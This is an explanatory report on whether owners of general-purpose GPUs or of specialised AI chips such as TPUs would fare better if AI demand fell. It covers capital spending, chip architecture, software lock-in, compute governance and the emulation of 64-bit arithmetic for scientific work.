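# General-purpose GPUs, specialised AI chips and the risk of falling AI demand: finance and compute governance

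## AI chips, their owners and the ways demand could fall

An accelerator is a chip that does many calculations in parallel and works beside a computer's ordinary processor, the CPU. Training a large AI model, or running one for millions of people, takes thousands of accelerators at once. The best known are graphics processing units (GPUs), programmable chips that were first designed for graphics and are now sold mostly for AI. Nvidia is the leading maker. GPUs can also do other work, such as simulating the weather or rendering films. Specialised AI chips, such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) and Amazon's Trainium, do mainly or only the arithmetic of neural networks. If demand for AI computing is lower than the industry has planned for, is the owner of a GPU safer than the owner of a chip that does only AI?

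The case for yes rests on redeployment, which means moving a chip to work other than the work its owner bought it for. A chip that can be redeployed should have a higher salvage value, which is the amount it is worth in its best remaining use, or on resale, after its first use has gone. Without a second use, a chip may become a stranded asset, meaning equipment that loses most of its value before its owner has recovered the cost, because demand, technology or the law has changed. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down* applies the term to both AI chips and data centres. Owners have little time to find a second use, because AI chips usually lose their economic value within a few years and deteriorate quickly under AI work, according to Mihir Kshirsagar of Princeton University, whom the article cites. Optical fibre from the dot-com boom, by contrast, served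 later owners for decades.

Some doubt that GPU owners would have much other use for their chips if AI demand fell. Kumar (2025), in *AI helped save the chip industry*, writes that the technologies in today's AI processors "aren't that useful for other purposes". Kumar is a professor of computer engineering, but the claim is one sentence in an opinion piece, with no supporting figures. Settling the question requires knowing what other work the chips could do, how much of it exists and what it pays.

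### Who owns the chips

The biggest owners are the hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta. They rent computing to others and use much of it themselves (Meta uses nearly all of its own). Several own both GPUs and specialised chips. Alphabet, Google's parent company, launched its first TPU in 2015 and has since told investors that it had reached the seventh generation, but it also uses Nvidia's GPUs. Microsoft (2026) runs its own Maia 200 chip alongside hardware from Nvidia and AMD, and says Maia delivers 30% more performance per dollar than the latest other hardware in its fleet. Maia is a captive chip, meaning that its designer is also its main user.

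A neocloud is a newer company that buys accelerators, often with borrowed money, and rents them out. AI companies train models and sell access to them. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, by the Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (January 2026), described OpenAI and Anthropic as renting their computing from cloud providers and owning no large data centres, so that much of their exposure lay in contracts. States also own accelerators, for public research and defence. Those chips mostly earn no rent, and a fall in the market would mean that public money had been poorly spent.

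Flexibility can come from a cloud company's range of customers and tasks, not only from its chips. CRN's *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* reported in October 2025 that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, called a "fungible" asset strategy key to the AI race. Capacity is fungible if a cloud company can shift it between customers and tasks. A hyperscaler with thousands of customers and its own products can do some of that even with specialised chips, while a neocloud with a few large tenants has less room to do so.

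Governments also have an interest as regulators. Compute governance means steering how AI is developed and used by regulating or controlling the hardware it runs on, for example through export controls on chips or a requirement to report very large training runs. Regulators and lenders both care whether a chip can be switched between AI and other work, but they may want opposite answers.

### What the money buys

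Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the capital spending that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta report each quarter. The four spent more than $210 billion in July to September 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. They plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year: about $220 billion by Amazon, $195–205 billion by Google, about $170 billion by Microsoft and $135–145 billion by Meta. The total is an imperfect measure of AI spending because it includes ordinary cloud equipment and Amazon's spending outside its cloud business, and leaves out neoclouds, states and every Chinese company. CoreWeave, the leading neocloud, alone planned to spend $35–39 billion, according to BNN Bloomberg's *CoreWeave shares, bonds slide further as AI debt fears mount* (2026).

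Roughly two thirds of capital spending goes on computing equipment. Alphabet put 65% of its third-quarter infrastructure spending into servers and networking gear, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% into data centres, with lives of seven to 40 years. At Microsoft, short-lived assets, mainly CPUs and GPUs, made up about two thirds of capital spending in April to June. Their share rose to about three quarters in July to September, partly because memory and storage had become more expensive (陆, 2026, *微软最新财报出炉*, Yicai).

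Carpinelli and colleagues reach a similar split from the bottom up. They estimate what it costs to put one Nvidia GB200 NVL72 into service in the United States, a cabinet of servers that holds 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs:

| Item | $ million per rack | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Server rack, including the chips | 3.00 | 67% |
| Electrical systems | 0.53 | 12% |
| Cooling | 0.38 | 8% |
| Building | 0.24 | 5% |
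| Land | 0.12 | 3% |
| Other | 0.24 | 5% |
| Total | 4.50 | 100% |

These figures exclude power plants because the estimate assumes that the data centre buys its electricity. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists cites a projection that US utilities will invest $1.4 trillion between 2025 and 2030, with data centres as the fastest-growing source of electricity demand.

If computing equipment makes up two thirds of spending across the four hyperscalers, they are spending about $490 billion on it in 2026, or somewhat less excluding Amazon's other businesses. The difference between GPUs and specialised chips matters for this part of their spending. A building with a strong power connection can house either type of chip, and its owner may well find another tenant.

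On the same estimates, an owner can keep a chip busy and still lose money on it. Running the rack costs about $190,000 a year, or 30 cents per GPU-hour. To recover the $4.5 million as well over six years, the rack would have to earn about $1.50 per GPU-hour, before interest and idle time. That figure is slightly too high, because the building lasts longer than six years. An owner who has already paid for the rack will accept any work that pays more than 30 cents per GPU-hour, because switching the rack off would lose more money. At 50 cents, however, the owner would not recover most of the $4.5 million.

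### A risk during a shortage

Computing power is scarce as of late 2026. Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, told analysts in October, "We still have demand that exceeds supply" (quoted in Chittum, 2026, *Why Big Tech earnings are a crucial report card*). The cause of the shortage has varied. A year earlier, CRN reported, Hood said Microsoft was short of space and power for chips, rather than the chips themselves.

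People who expected demand to fall before now have been wrong, at least about the timing. In July 2025, Kumar pointed to paused Microsoft projects and to reports that Meta, Amazon and Google had cut their GPU orders. Spending by the four companies then almost doubled. But they also now have more to lose if demand falls. At the end of September 2026, according to Fitzgerald, Alphabet had $924 billion of future purchase commitments for computing, energy and other inputs it had yet to use.

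Carpinelli and colleagues describe the risk as two-sided. Companies that build too little in a strong market have to ration their services or raise prices, and may lose customers to rivals. Carpinelli and colleagues also cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that after two years of roughly 1,000% annual growth, nobody can forecast the third year with useful precision. Under those conditions, a company can make a reasonable decision and still order too many chips.

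### Five events that go by one name

"Falling demand" can refer to any of five events: lower use, higher efficiency, a change of work, loss of credit, and limits. Each affects existing chips differently, so how much it helps that a chip is programmable depends on the event. One event can also cause another, as when a jump in efficiency frightens lenders.

*Lower use* is the simplest of these. People and firms buy fewer AI services than the industry built for, and both kinds of chip lose income. If only one owner loses customers, it can look for other AI customers for either kind of chip. If the whole market shrinks, GPU owners can turn to work outside AI, which specialised chips can't do, but they will all be looking for that work at the same time. It would have to absorb a good part of a stock that is growing by hundreds of billions of dollars a year. A programmable chip therefore helps,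 probably most for owners who move first, but by no more than the outside work can pay. The owner's other income may matter more than the type of chip. Carpinelli and colleagues expect independent AI companies to be more vulnerable to overcapacity than conglomerates with several sources of revenue.

Under *efficiency*, people use as much AI as before, or more, but better software means that fewer chips are needed. Such improvements are already happening. Microsoft reported in July 2026 that it had quadrupled the throughput of its Copilot assistant since January, and that a new voice model had cut GPU costs in one of its business products by 89%. Meta expects to make Muse, its AI system, more than ten times as cost-efficient within a year. Whether chips then stand idle depends on how fast use grows. If each chip does ten times the work and use grows fourfold, the owner needs 60% fewer chips;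 if use grows twelvefold, the owner needs more. So far use has grown fast enough to offset the gains, at least at Microsoft, which was still short of capacity in October.

If efficiency gains reduce the number of chips AI needs, programmability helps a chip's owner only modestly. The AI work continues, but it goes to whichever chips can do it at the lowest cost, often the newest GPUs or specialised chips. Outside programmers can implement a new technique on a GPU without waiting for the chip's designer, but a company that designs both its chips and its models can match that for its own purposes. Microsoft, for example, gets 40% better performance per watt when it runs its own models on Maia. A GPU owner can also move surplus chips to work outside AI, on the same terms as when AI use falls.

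GPUs have the greatest advantage over specialised chips in a *change of work*, where spending on AI holds up but moves to a different kind of computing. Developers may spend less on training models and more on running them, or adopt a new model design that relies on operations other than matrix multiplication. A GPU owner can adapt by loading new software, while a specialised chip remains useful only if the new work is similar enough to the old. Google has kept its TPU line going through a decade of change in AI by designing new generations, but this does little for anyone who holds an old one. Owners can still move older accelerators of both kinds to lighter AI tasks, which Carpinelli and colleagues count as extending a chip's economic life. GPU owners would also lose out if spending moved from accelerators to CPUs. Nadella told investors in July that CPUs are just as important as GPUs for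 running agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps.

*Loss of credit* can happen while demand for chips still exceeds supply. BNN Bloomberg reported that the yield on CoreWeave's bonds passed 16% in October 2026, a level that indicates distress, while the Nvidia processors it rents out remained in short supply. CoreWeave owes around $50 billion. Hyperscalers are also raising outside money. According to *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (Rijo, 2026), Alphabet's capital spending in the third quarter was 121% of its operating cash flow, and the company sold $12.4 billion of stock and $28.7 billion of notes.

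If lenders withdraw, buyers order fewer new chips, and existing chips may earn more for a while because fewer new ones will compete with them. This favours owners without debt, whatever chips they own. An owner who cannot refinance has to sell, and it then matters how many others could use the chips. GPUs have an advantage in such a sale because they trade on an open market and many companies already have software for them. This advantage is separate from their ability to do non-AI work. Captive chips have few outside buyers, though Google now sells TPU systems to other companies, and their owners are mostly the firms least likely to face a forced sale. If the AI companies that rent chips also lose their funding, they would rent less, so the loss of credit would reduce chip use.

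The last way demand could fall is through *limits*, which a law, a treaty or the AI companies themselves might set. Fitzgerald thinks the four hyperscalers' capital spending will probably reach a trillion dollars in 2027, unless there is serious "pacing" of the AI market, which apparently means a deliberate slowdown. The effect of a limit on chip owners depends on what it restricts. A cap on the size of training runs would still let them use either kind of chip to run existing models. A ban on some broader class of AI work would idle specialised chips, while GPUs could still be used for simulation or graphics. If a rule covers chips by their performance, regardless of use, GPU owners may get no exemption for non-AI work. The GPU's flexibility could even be a disadvantage, because a GPU that simulates the climate one month can train a model the next, and an inspector who has to rule that out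 may want it monitored or switched off.

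## How programmable GPUs and specialised AI chips are

Neural networks spend most of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. In a typical step, the chip multiplies a table of inputs by a table of weights, which are set during training. Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, has weight tables of 4,096 by 4,096 numbers. Putting 1,024 tokens (words or parts of words) through one of them takes about 17 billion multiplications, each followed by an addition. The input and weight tables together hold only 21 million numbers. If a chip fetched both numbers from main memory for every multiplication, it would make 34 billion fetches, and a fetch takes far more time and energy than a multiplication. Designers therefore try to make chips that fetch each number once and use it many times. GPUs and TPUs do this in different ways, which is the main reason GPUs run a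 much wider range of programs well than TPUs do.

### The same multiplication on a GPU and a TPU

On a GPU, software first divides the result into tiles. This example has 256 tiles if each contains 128 by 128 numbers. Each tile goes to a group of threads. A thread is a sequence of instructions, and a large GPU keeps many thousands in progress. The threads copy the inputs and weights they need from main memory into small, fast memories beside the cores. On the way, the data pass through caches, where circuits automatically store recently used numbers for quick reuse. The threads then send small blocks of numbers to the matrix units. On Nvidia's V100, from 2017, each matrix unit multiplied two 4-by-4 blocks in one step. The general-purpose cores do the remaining work, such as applying a function to each result, and write the tile to main memory.

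When one group of threads is waiting for data, the GPU switches to another group whose data have arrived. It does this while the program runs, so nobody has to plan every step beforehand. A GPU can therefore handle branching code, odd-sized tables and memory addresses that depend on earlier results. This flexibility takes extra energy, because reading instructions, tracking threads and managing caches all use power on top of the multiplications themselves. Matrix units reduce this overhead because one instruction covers many multiplications.

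A TPU does most of its arithmetic in a systolic array, a grid of multipliers through which data flow in a fixed pattern. Suppose the grid is 256 by 256. The chip first loads a block of weights, one for each multiplier. The inputs then enter at the left edge and move one multiplier to the right each clock cycle. Each multiplier multiplies the passing input by its own weight, adds the product to a running total from above, and passes the new total down. Finished sums come out at the bottom. The chip reads each input once and uses it 256 times as it crosses the grid, without a cache lookup or separate instruction for each multiplication.

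A compiler, the program that turns a developer's code into instructions for the chip, fixes the timetable before the run begins. A TPU can therefore omit much of a GPU's scheduling circuitry, but the method works best when the size of each table and the location of the data are known in advance. A fixed grid also leaves multipliers idle if the table doesn't fit. A weight table 100 columns wide fills 78% of a 128-wide grid but only 39% of a 256-wide one. Google accepted that risk for efficiency when it moved from 128-by-128 grids to 256-by-256 in Trillium, its sixth TPU generation. Patel, Xie and Nishball (2025) report in *TPUv7* that this doubled the peak arithmetic rate compared with the earlier v5p, on a similar area of silicon and with much less power.

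TPUs are less efficient when a program's data are scattered across memory. The TPU's main core loads 512 bytes at a time, so a program that needs 4 bytes from each of many places wastes over 99% of what it loads. TPUs are also slow at sorting. They have other units for operations on lists and single numbers, and developers can write their own routines, or kernels, in a language called Pallas. TPUs are therefore programmable, but they run only a narrow range of programs fast.

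### From gaming cards to a chip with one model built in

Nvidia's case for GPUs is that they offer more "versatility, and fungibility" than ASICs. An ASIC is an application-specific integrated circuit, the industry's usual term for a specialised chip. Nvidia made the statement in November 2025 after reports that Meta might buy TPUs, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google TPUs garner attention as AI chip alternative* (2025). There are many degrees of specialisation between the two, and the order in the middle of this scale is approximate:

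| Chip | What an owner can run on it | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gaming GPU | Graphics and most parallel programs | Consumer product |
| Data-centre GPU | Most parallel programs, little graphics | Leading type of AI chip |
| TPU, Trainium | Most neural networks, in training and use | In service; Google also sells TPUs |
| Groq LPU | Trained models, spread over many chips | Nvidia has licensed the technology |
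| Etched | Trained models, no longer only transformers | First customer delivery in August |
| Taalas HC1 | One model, with small adjustments | AMD bought Taalas in November |

Gaming GPUs rank first because they keep the circuits for drawing images, which data-centre GPUs have largely dropped. But they have less memory and slower links to other chips, so they are poorly suited to the largest models.

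Reuther, Michaleas and colleagues (2025), in *Lincoln AI Computing Survey (LAICS) and Trends*, class both Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as "tensor" accelerators and describe Amazon's chips as having several cores of this type. Despite this specialisation, both chips are used for demanding work. In November 2025, Patel and colleagues reported that Google's Gemini 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus, which they considered the two best models in the world, relied mostly on TPUs and Trainium. The seventh-generation TPU, Ironwood, came within about 10% of Nvidia's GB200 in peak arithmetic and memory bandwidth, though it became generally available a year after the GB200.

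Groq's chip, the language processing unit (LPU), is designed to run trained models. According to Nvidia, it keeps its working data in 500 MB of memory on the chip. The compiler and other software control where data is stored and when it moves, whereas a GPU uses caches. This keeps delays short and consistent. But the weights alone of a model with 70 billion one-byte weights would fill 140 LPUs, while one Blackwell GPU with 192 GB could hold them all. A handful of spare LPUs is therefore of little use to their owner. Nvidia still licensed Groq's technology in December 2025, a month after its statement on versatility, in a deal reported at $20 billion. It unveiled the Groq 3 LPU in March 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026).

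Etched, a start-up, set out to make a chip only for transformers, the family of designs behind nearly all large language models, but it has since widened its aim. By August 2026 its systems were running "non-transformer designs", according to StorageNewsletter's *Etched Raises $700 Million at a $21 Billion Valuation*. The article also reports the first delivery, to the trading firm Jane Street, and more than $1 billion in customer contracts. Etched's *Frontier Inference Clusters* describes arrays of multipliers that can split into smaller arrays, which should leave fewer multipliers idle when the tables being multiplied are small. The company also runs these circuits at under half the voltage of most AI chips, and reports using more than 80% of peak arithmetic on models with a trillion weights. Etched evidently saw value in running other designs, though this doesn't prove that a transformer-only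 chip would have failed.

Taalas, a Toronto start-up, went furthest in specialising. Its HC1 chip has the weights of Llama 3.1 8B built into its circuits, so it never has to fetch them from external memory. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Taalas's chief executive, Bajic, gives its speed as 17,000 tokens a second for each user. Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*, whose author has worked for Taalas as a contractor, gives speeds on the same model of about 2,000 for Cerebras, a maker of very large AI chips, and about 600 for Groq. According to both accounts, the model gives worse answers on HC1 than on a GPU, because Taalas compressed many of the weights to 3 bits each.

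The owner of an HC1 can change how much text the model handles at once and add low-rank adapters, small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour. Replacing the model means making a new chip. Taalas says this takes two months. It can be that quick because only two of roughly 100 metal layers differ from one model to the next, according to Futurum's *AMD Acquires Taalas to Advance AI Workload Optimization*. This helps the manufacturer far more than the owner of a finished chip. The first product was also late by the standards of AI. Willison's *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second* (2026) points out that it was shown in February 2026 with a model from July 2024.

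AMD plans to combine the technology with its own Instinct GPUs so that customers can choose different hardware for different work (AMD, 2026). It completed the purchase on 17 November for about $2.9 billion, of which up to $1.4 billion depends on certain conditions (박, 2026, *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*). Both big GPU makers have now paid for designs far less flexible than their own.

### How much of a data-centre GPU is specialised

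TD Securities' *AI Infrastructure* (2025) rejects the contrast between GPUs and specialised AI chips. It argues that "modern datacenter GPUs are ASICs", since they contain very little graphics processing and exist to speed up AI. On this view, the useful distinction is between merchant chips, which anyone can buy, and custom chips, which a company designs for itself. Reuther and colleagues classify GPUs separately, but they also call Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell generations "true transformer/generative AI accelerators".

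One way to test the claim is to check how much of a GPU's arithmetic comes from its matrix units. Nvidia's specifications give the following peak rates, in trillions of operations a second. The matrix figures exclude the doubled rates Nvidia advertises for matrices with many zeros.

| GPU | Announced | Matrix units, 16-bit | General-purpose cores, 32-bit | Matrix share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
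| V100 | 2017 | 125 | 15.7 | 89% |
| A100 | 2020 | 312 | 19.5 | 94% |
| H100 | 2022 | 989 | 67 | 94% |
| B200 | 2024 | about 2,250 | about 75 | 97% |

This comparison somewhat overstates the matrix units' share, because they are working with shorter numbers. General-purpose cores can also do 16-bit arithmetic, and do it faster than 32-bit. If both kinds of unit use 16-bit numbers, the matrix units' share is 80% on the V100 and 88% on the H100. But AI developers increasingly use 4-bit numbers. The B200's matrix units are about four times as fast with these as with 16-bit numbers, which raises their share to about 99%.

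By this measure TD Securities is right, and more so for the B200 than for the V100, although the share hardly changed between the A100 and the H100. But the chips still have general-purpose cores, whose 32-bit speed rose nearly fivefold between the V100 and the B200, while the matrix units' 16-bit speed rose 18-fold. The B200 is therefore better than the V100 for ordinary 32-bit programs. The trend is less favourable for FP64, the 64-bit arithmetic used in many scientific simulations. TD Securities itself expects merchant chips to have a wider scope than custom ones because of their programmability.

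The table is still bad news for an owner who hopes to redeploy GPUs. A program that doesn't use the matrix units reaches only about 3% of the B200's peak arithmetic rate, but the owner paid for the other 97% too. Peak rates don't measure value, and many programs depend more on memory than on arithmetic. But the chip's AI performance, which sets its price during a boom, is a poor guide to its worth in other work.

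### When AI itself changes

Most owners would rather find other AI work for a chip than leave AI altogether. How easily they can find it depends on what has changed.

Google's TPUs have already been through one large change in model design. Until 2023, Google's main AI work was recommendation models, which support its search and advertising businesses. These do little arithmetic for each number they fetch, so Google could give the fourth and fifth TPU generations far less computing power than Nvidia's best GPUs of the time. Large language models need much more arithmetic, and Google redesigned the TPU accordingly. Patel and colleagues identify Trillium and Ironwood as the first generations after that shift. The older chips were still useful, since Google had trained every version of Gemini entirely on TPUs, including those released before Trillium.

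New software helped TPUs considerably with a later change, the mixture-of-experts model. In these models, each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks, called experts, chosen according to the token. The usual routine sorts tokens by expert and sends each group to the chips that hold that expert. TPUs did this badly, partly because they sort slowly. Google's engineers wrote a new routine that handles one expert per chip at a time and needs no sorting. One of them reported that it ran three to four times as fast as the existing TPU routines.

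The TPU's SparseCore, a separate unit made for the old recommendation work, may also help here. It looks up scattered entries in large tables and can read as little as 4 bytes at a time. It was still hard to program in late 2025, but Patel and colleagues suspect that it could eventually let TPUs send tokens to experts much as GPUs do. GPU owners had less need to wait for such improvements, since their chips could already sort and fetch scattered data reasonably well.

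A GPU's programmability helps less with *number formats*, because its matrix units multiply only the formats that their designers built into them. The V100's matrix units can't use bfloat16, a 16-bit format from Google that became standard for training large models, and Nvidia added it in the A100. Owners of older chips can store a model in a newer, shorter format and convert the numbers before multiplying them, which saves memory but doesn't speed up the multiplication. A GPU's general-purpose cores can imitate almost any format, at a fraction of the speed. Taalas, whose chips are among the least programmable, had to choose a format before the industry had settled on one, and built its own 3-bit type into its first chips. The second generation will use standard 4-bit numbers, but the first chips can't be changed to use them.

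As chips shift from training models to running them, memory speed matters more relative to arithmetic. In training, a chip works on many tokens at once, so it can use each weight many times after fetching it. When a model writes an answer, it produces one token at a time, so with a single user the chip fetches every weight for each token and uses it only once. Operators process many users' requests together so that the chip can use each fetched weight several times, but memory speed often remains the limit. Reuther and colleagues describe the same shift across the industry, from multiplying tables by tables towards multiplying tables by single columns of numbers, with more memory bandwidth to compensate.

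Software cannot add memory to a finished chip, whether a GPU or a TPU. The Trillium TPU had two stacks of high-bandwidth memory, against five or six on Nvidia's H100 and H200. Patel and colleagues call it "painful to use for novices", although skilled users could get very good value from it. Ironwood nearly closed the memory gap. TPUs may even do better than GPUs on some work that depends on memory. Patel and colleagues cite evidence that a TPU uses more of its available bandwidth than a GPU does when loading small blocks of data, such as one expert from one layer of a model. More specialised chips are at risk if spending moves back from using models to training them, because chips such as Groq's LPUs would be hard to adapt to training.

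The connections between chips add some flexibility beyond that of the individual chips. Google groups Ironwood TPUs in cubes of 64 and connects the cubes through optical switches that can be reconfigured for each job. In late 2025 it offered groups of four to 2,048 chips, and the design allows up to 9,216. Any cube can connect to any other, so after a large training run Google can divide the system among many smaller jobs. It can also leave out a faulty cube. Nvidia's comparable high-speed groups had 72 GPUs.

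### Software and the next owner

A chip's software limits how flexibly it can be used. The standard for GPUs is CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, together with a large collection of ready-made routines. TPUs depend on XLA, a Google compiler that works most smoothly with JAX, Google's framework for writing models. Many AI developers instead use PyTorch, a framework that came out of Meta. Tom's Hardware explains that moving from CUDA to XLA means rewriting or retuning code, dealing with different bottlenecks and sometimes learning a new framework.

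Meta's experience shows that this friction can drive customers away from a chip. Between 2020 and 2023, a few of its research teams used TPUs through an add-on that connected PyTorch to XLA. The add-on was awkward to use and never widely adopted, according to Patel and colleagues, and Meta cancelled the contracts in 2023. In October 2025 Google announced a new version that would run PyTorch directly on TPUs, mainly to win Meta back. Google has also been adding TPU support to vLLM and SGLang, two popular open programs for serving models.

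The same TPU can therefore be worth very different amounts to different users. A benchmark in November 2025 put Trillium's performance per dollar at about a fifth of that of Nvidia's GPUs. Patel and colleagues dispute the result because the test used vLLM, whose TPU version was only a couple of months old, and a list price that no large customer pays. They say that Google and Anthropic, with their own software, get better value from TPUs than they would from Nvidia's chips. Anthropic employs former Google compiler specialists who write kernels for its models. Patel and colleagues think it can use 40% of a TPU's peak arithmetic in training, while 30% is typical for Nvidia's GPUs. The 40% is an estimate, but the reasoning behind it is sound. If Anthropic sold its TPUs, most buyers would have no such team and would offer less than the chips were worth to Anthropic.

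They would also depend on Google. In late 2025 the TPU version of XLA was still closed-source, as were the software that operates the chips and the code for training across several large groups of them. Outside users often could not see what had caused a fault. Anthropic has agreed to buy 400,000 Ironwood chips outright, and it will need Google to keep the compiler up to date for as long as the chips are in service. GPU owners depend on Nvidia in a similar way, but far more outsiders know how to program Nvidia's chips and have a reason to keep old ones running.

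### The hardware lottery

Changes in AI affect chips, but chips also influence which changes happen. In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) uses the title phrase for cases in which a research idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, even though other ideas may be as good or better. Hooker gives examples from early computer science of ideas that looked like failures because they suited existing machines poorly, but later succeeded. Hooker argues that specialised chips make the hardware lottery matter more, because they make it more expensive to pursue unconventional ideas.

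This is a problem for research, but it offers chip owners some protection. Companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on hardware that multiplies matrices well, so a new kind of model that relies on other operations would run slowly on nearly every chip in service. Few developers would pay to test whether it worked better at scale. A sudden move away from matrix multiplication is therefore less likely than the pace of AI research might suggest.

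Extropic's *Z1T* (2026) illustrates the pressure on new chipmakers to support transformers. Extropic makes chips that compute with random signals, and for several years it concentrated on models that suited them. In September 2026 it presented a family of transformer-like models adapted to its hardware, because transformers account for so much of the computing that customers pay for. It reports energy savings of more than 100 times over GPUs. It is also studying how to split work between its chips and existing ones, citing the many matrix-multiplying accelerators already in use.

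The protection is uneven, however. Most developers try out new ideas on GPUs, so an idea that suits GPUs can spread even if it runs badly on a TPU. For example, while a model is answering, vLLM keeps the intermediate results for each conversation in small pages scattered around the chip's memory and looks up their addresses. GPUs handle this well but TPUs don't, so Google had to write kernels that fetch the data for the next conversation while the chip is still working on the current one. Google had the resources to do this, and many of its customers wanted the method. The owner of a less common chip, or of one whose maker has closed, might have to write such kernels alone or go without the method.

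## What AI chips can do outside AI, and what that work would pay

Scientists and engineers ran simulations on GPUs before AI companies bought them in bulk, so they are the obvious users for surplus chips. Much of their work needs 64-bit arithmetic (FP64), which keeps about 16 significant digits of each number, while 32-bit arithmetic keeps about seven. A climate or airflow model calculates each state of a system from the previous one, many thousands of times, so small rounding errors can grow until they spoil the result. Rounding errors do far less harm in neural networks, so a chip designer who cares mainly about AI has little reason to provide FP64.

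### FP64 on Nvidia's chips

*Sizing Up Compute Engines For HPC Work At 64-Bit Precision* (The Next Platform) traces FP64 speeds from 2012 onwards, and *Double-Precision Matrix Multiplication Emulation via Ozaki-II Scheme with FP8 Quantization* (Uchino, Ozaki and Imamura, 2026) lists them for the latest chips. The peak rates below are in teraflops (trillions of operations a second).

| GPU | Year | General-purpose cores | Matrix units |
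|---|---|---|---|
| K20 | 2012 | about 1.2 | none |
| A100 | 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 |
| H100 | 2022 | 33.5 | 67 |
| B200 | 2024 | 37 | 37 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 33 | 33 |

The B300, or Blackwell Ultra, has about 3% of the B200's FP64 speed, which puts it level with Nvidia's chips from 2012. In exchange, its peak rate for 4-bit numbers is 14,000 teraflops, up from the B200's 9,000. Nvidia lists 100 teraflops of FP64 for a whole GB300 rack with 72 GPUs, which three H100s can match using only their general-purpose cores.

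Many simulations spend most of their time waiting for data from memory, but the B300's FP64 arithmetic has been cut so far that it can slow even these. *FP8 is All You Need (Part 1)* (Matsuoka, 2026) gives the example of a stencil, which updates each cell of a grid from its own value and those of its six neighbours. A stencil does about half an operation for each byte it reads. The B300 can read 8 terabytes a second, enough for 4 teraflops, but its FP64 units can do only about 1.3. The H100, which is older and cheaper, reads less than half as fast but is still better for this work, because its memory allows about 1.7 teraflops.

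### Rebuilding FP64 from small numbers

Software can recover some of the lost speed by splitting FP64 work into pieces that the matrix units can handle. The usual technique is the Ozaki method, whose first version resembles long multiplication. To multiply 1,234 by 5,678 on a calculator that only takes two-digit numbers, you can split them into 12 and 34, and 56 and 78. You then multiply each part of the first number by each part of the second, put the four products in the right columns and add them up to get the exact answer, 7,006,652.

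On a GPU, the software scales the numbers so that it can treat them as integers, then cuts each one into 8-bit slices. *Guaranteed DGEMM Accuracy While Using Reduced Precision Tensor Cores* (Schwarz, Bayraktar and colleagues, 2025) shows that seven slices can hold the 53 significant bits of an FP64 number. Each table of FP64 numbers becomes seven tables of small integers. To multiply two FP64 tables, the matrix units multiply 49 pairs of integer tables, or 28 if the software skips the pairs that contribute least.

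The second version, Ozaki-II, uses remainders. For 17 times 23, for example, dividing 17 by 7, 8 and 9 leaves remainders of 3, 1 and 8, and dividing 23 by the same numbers leaves 2, 7 and 5. Multiplying the matching remainders gives 6, 7 and 40, and dividing these by 7, 8 and 9 respectively leaves 6, 7 and 4. The only number from 0 to 503 with those three remainders is 391, the correct product. With 14 well-chosen divisors, none above 256, the range is wide enough for FP64, and the matrix units need only 14 multiplications.

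This works well on a B200, which is as fast with 8-bit integers (INT8) as with 8-bit floating-point numbers (FP8). On the B300, Nvidia cut the INT8 rate from 4,500 to 150 trillion operations a second, so Uchino and colleagues adapted Ozaki-II to use FP8. Because FP8 can represent every integer only from −16 to 16, the software has to split each remainder in two. This raises the total to 36 multiplications, plus one more to choose a safe scale. A GB300 can do 5,000 trillion FP8 operations a second, and dividing by 37 gives 135 teraflops of FP64, the ceiling in Matsuoka's model. That is a hundred times the chip's native FP64 speed, but nobody should expect to reach it in practice.

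Measured gains on other chips are more modest. Nvidia (2026) reports up to 147 teraflops on the GB200, 3.9 times its native speed, and up to 175 on Rubin, 5.5 times its native speed. The method speeds up only matrix multiplications, so a complete quantum-chemistry calculation at full precision ran only 1.4 times as fast as it did natively on the GB200, and twice as fast on Rubin. If the multiplications in the GB200 run became 3.9 times as fast, they originally took up about 40% of the running time.

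The method also works poorly on small tables and when memory is limited. Uchino and colleagues found that on a B200, emulation reached only 10–70% of native speed when the result was a table of 1,024 by 1,024. For tables of 16,384 by 16,384, the method needed 27 GB of working space with INT8 and 55 GB with FP8, while the two inputs and the result take up about 6 GB in total. Programs can save memory by working through the tables in blocks, but they then run somewhat slower.

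Numbers of very different sizes cause another problem, because the integers in a row share one scale and the software needs extra slices to keep the smallest ones accurate. Schwarz and colleagues at Nvidia built a safeguard that checks the inputs, estimates how many slices they need and switches to native FP64 if emulation would be slow or unsafe. The safeguard adds less than 10% to the running time. Switching to native FP64 works well on a B200 but is slow on a B300, which runs it at 1.2 teraflops.

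How much of science can use the method is disputed, and both sides have a commercial interest in selling chips. AMD says the method suits less than 10% of supercomputing workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). Matsuoka, who directs Japan's RIKEN Center for Computational Science, argues that FP8 units could handle most matrix-based simulation, including work limited by memory speed. But his argument relies on a model with important constants that haven't been measured, and even that model predicts poor performance on some common tasks. With current software, calculations on sparse matrices, in which most entries are zero, fall back on the native FP64 units. Three-dimensional Fourier transforms would take 4.9 to 6.7 times as long as they would if the B300's memory speed were the only limit.

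Nvidia's plans suggest that emulation is not enough. *Avec Rubin HPC, NVIDIA dévoile un monstre* (Guyot, 2026) reports that the company intends to release a separate GPU for simulation, Rubin HPC, in 2028. AMD's rival MI430X is due in 2027, and AMD (2026) projects that it will deliver more than 200 teraflops of native FP64. Laboratories will soon be able to compare surplus AI chips with new ones made for their work.

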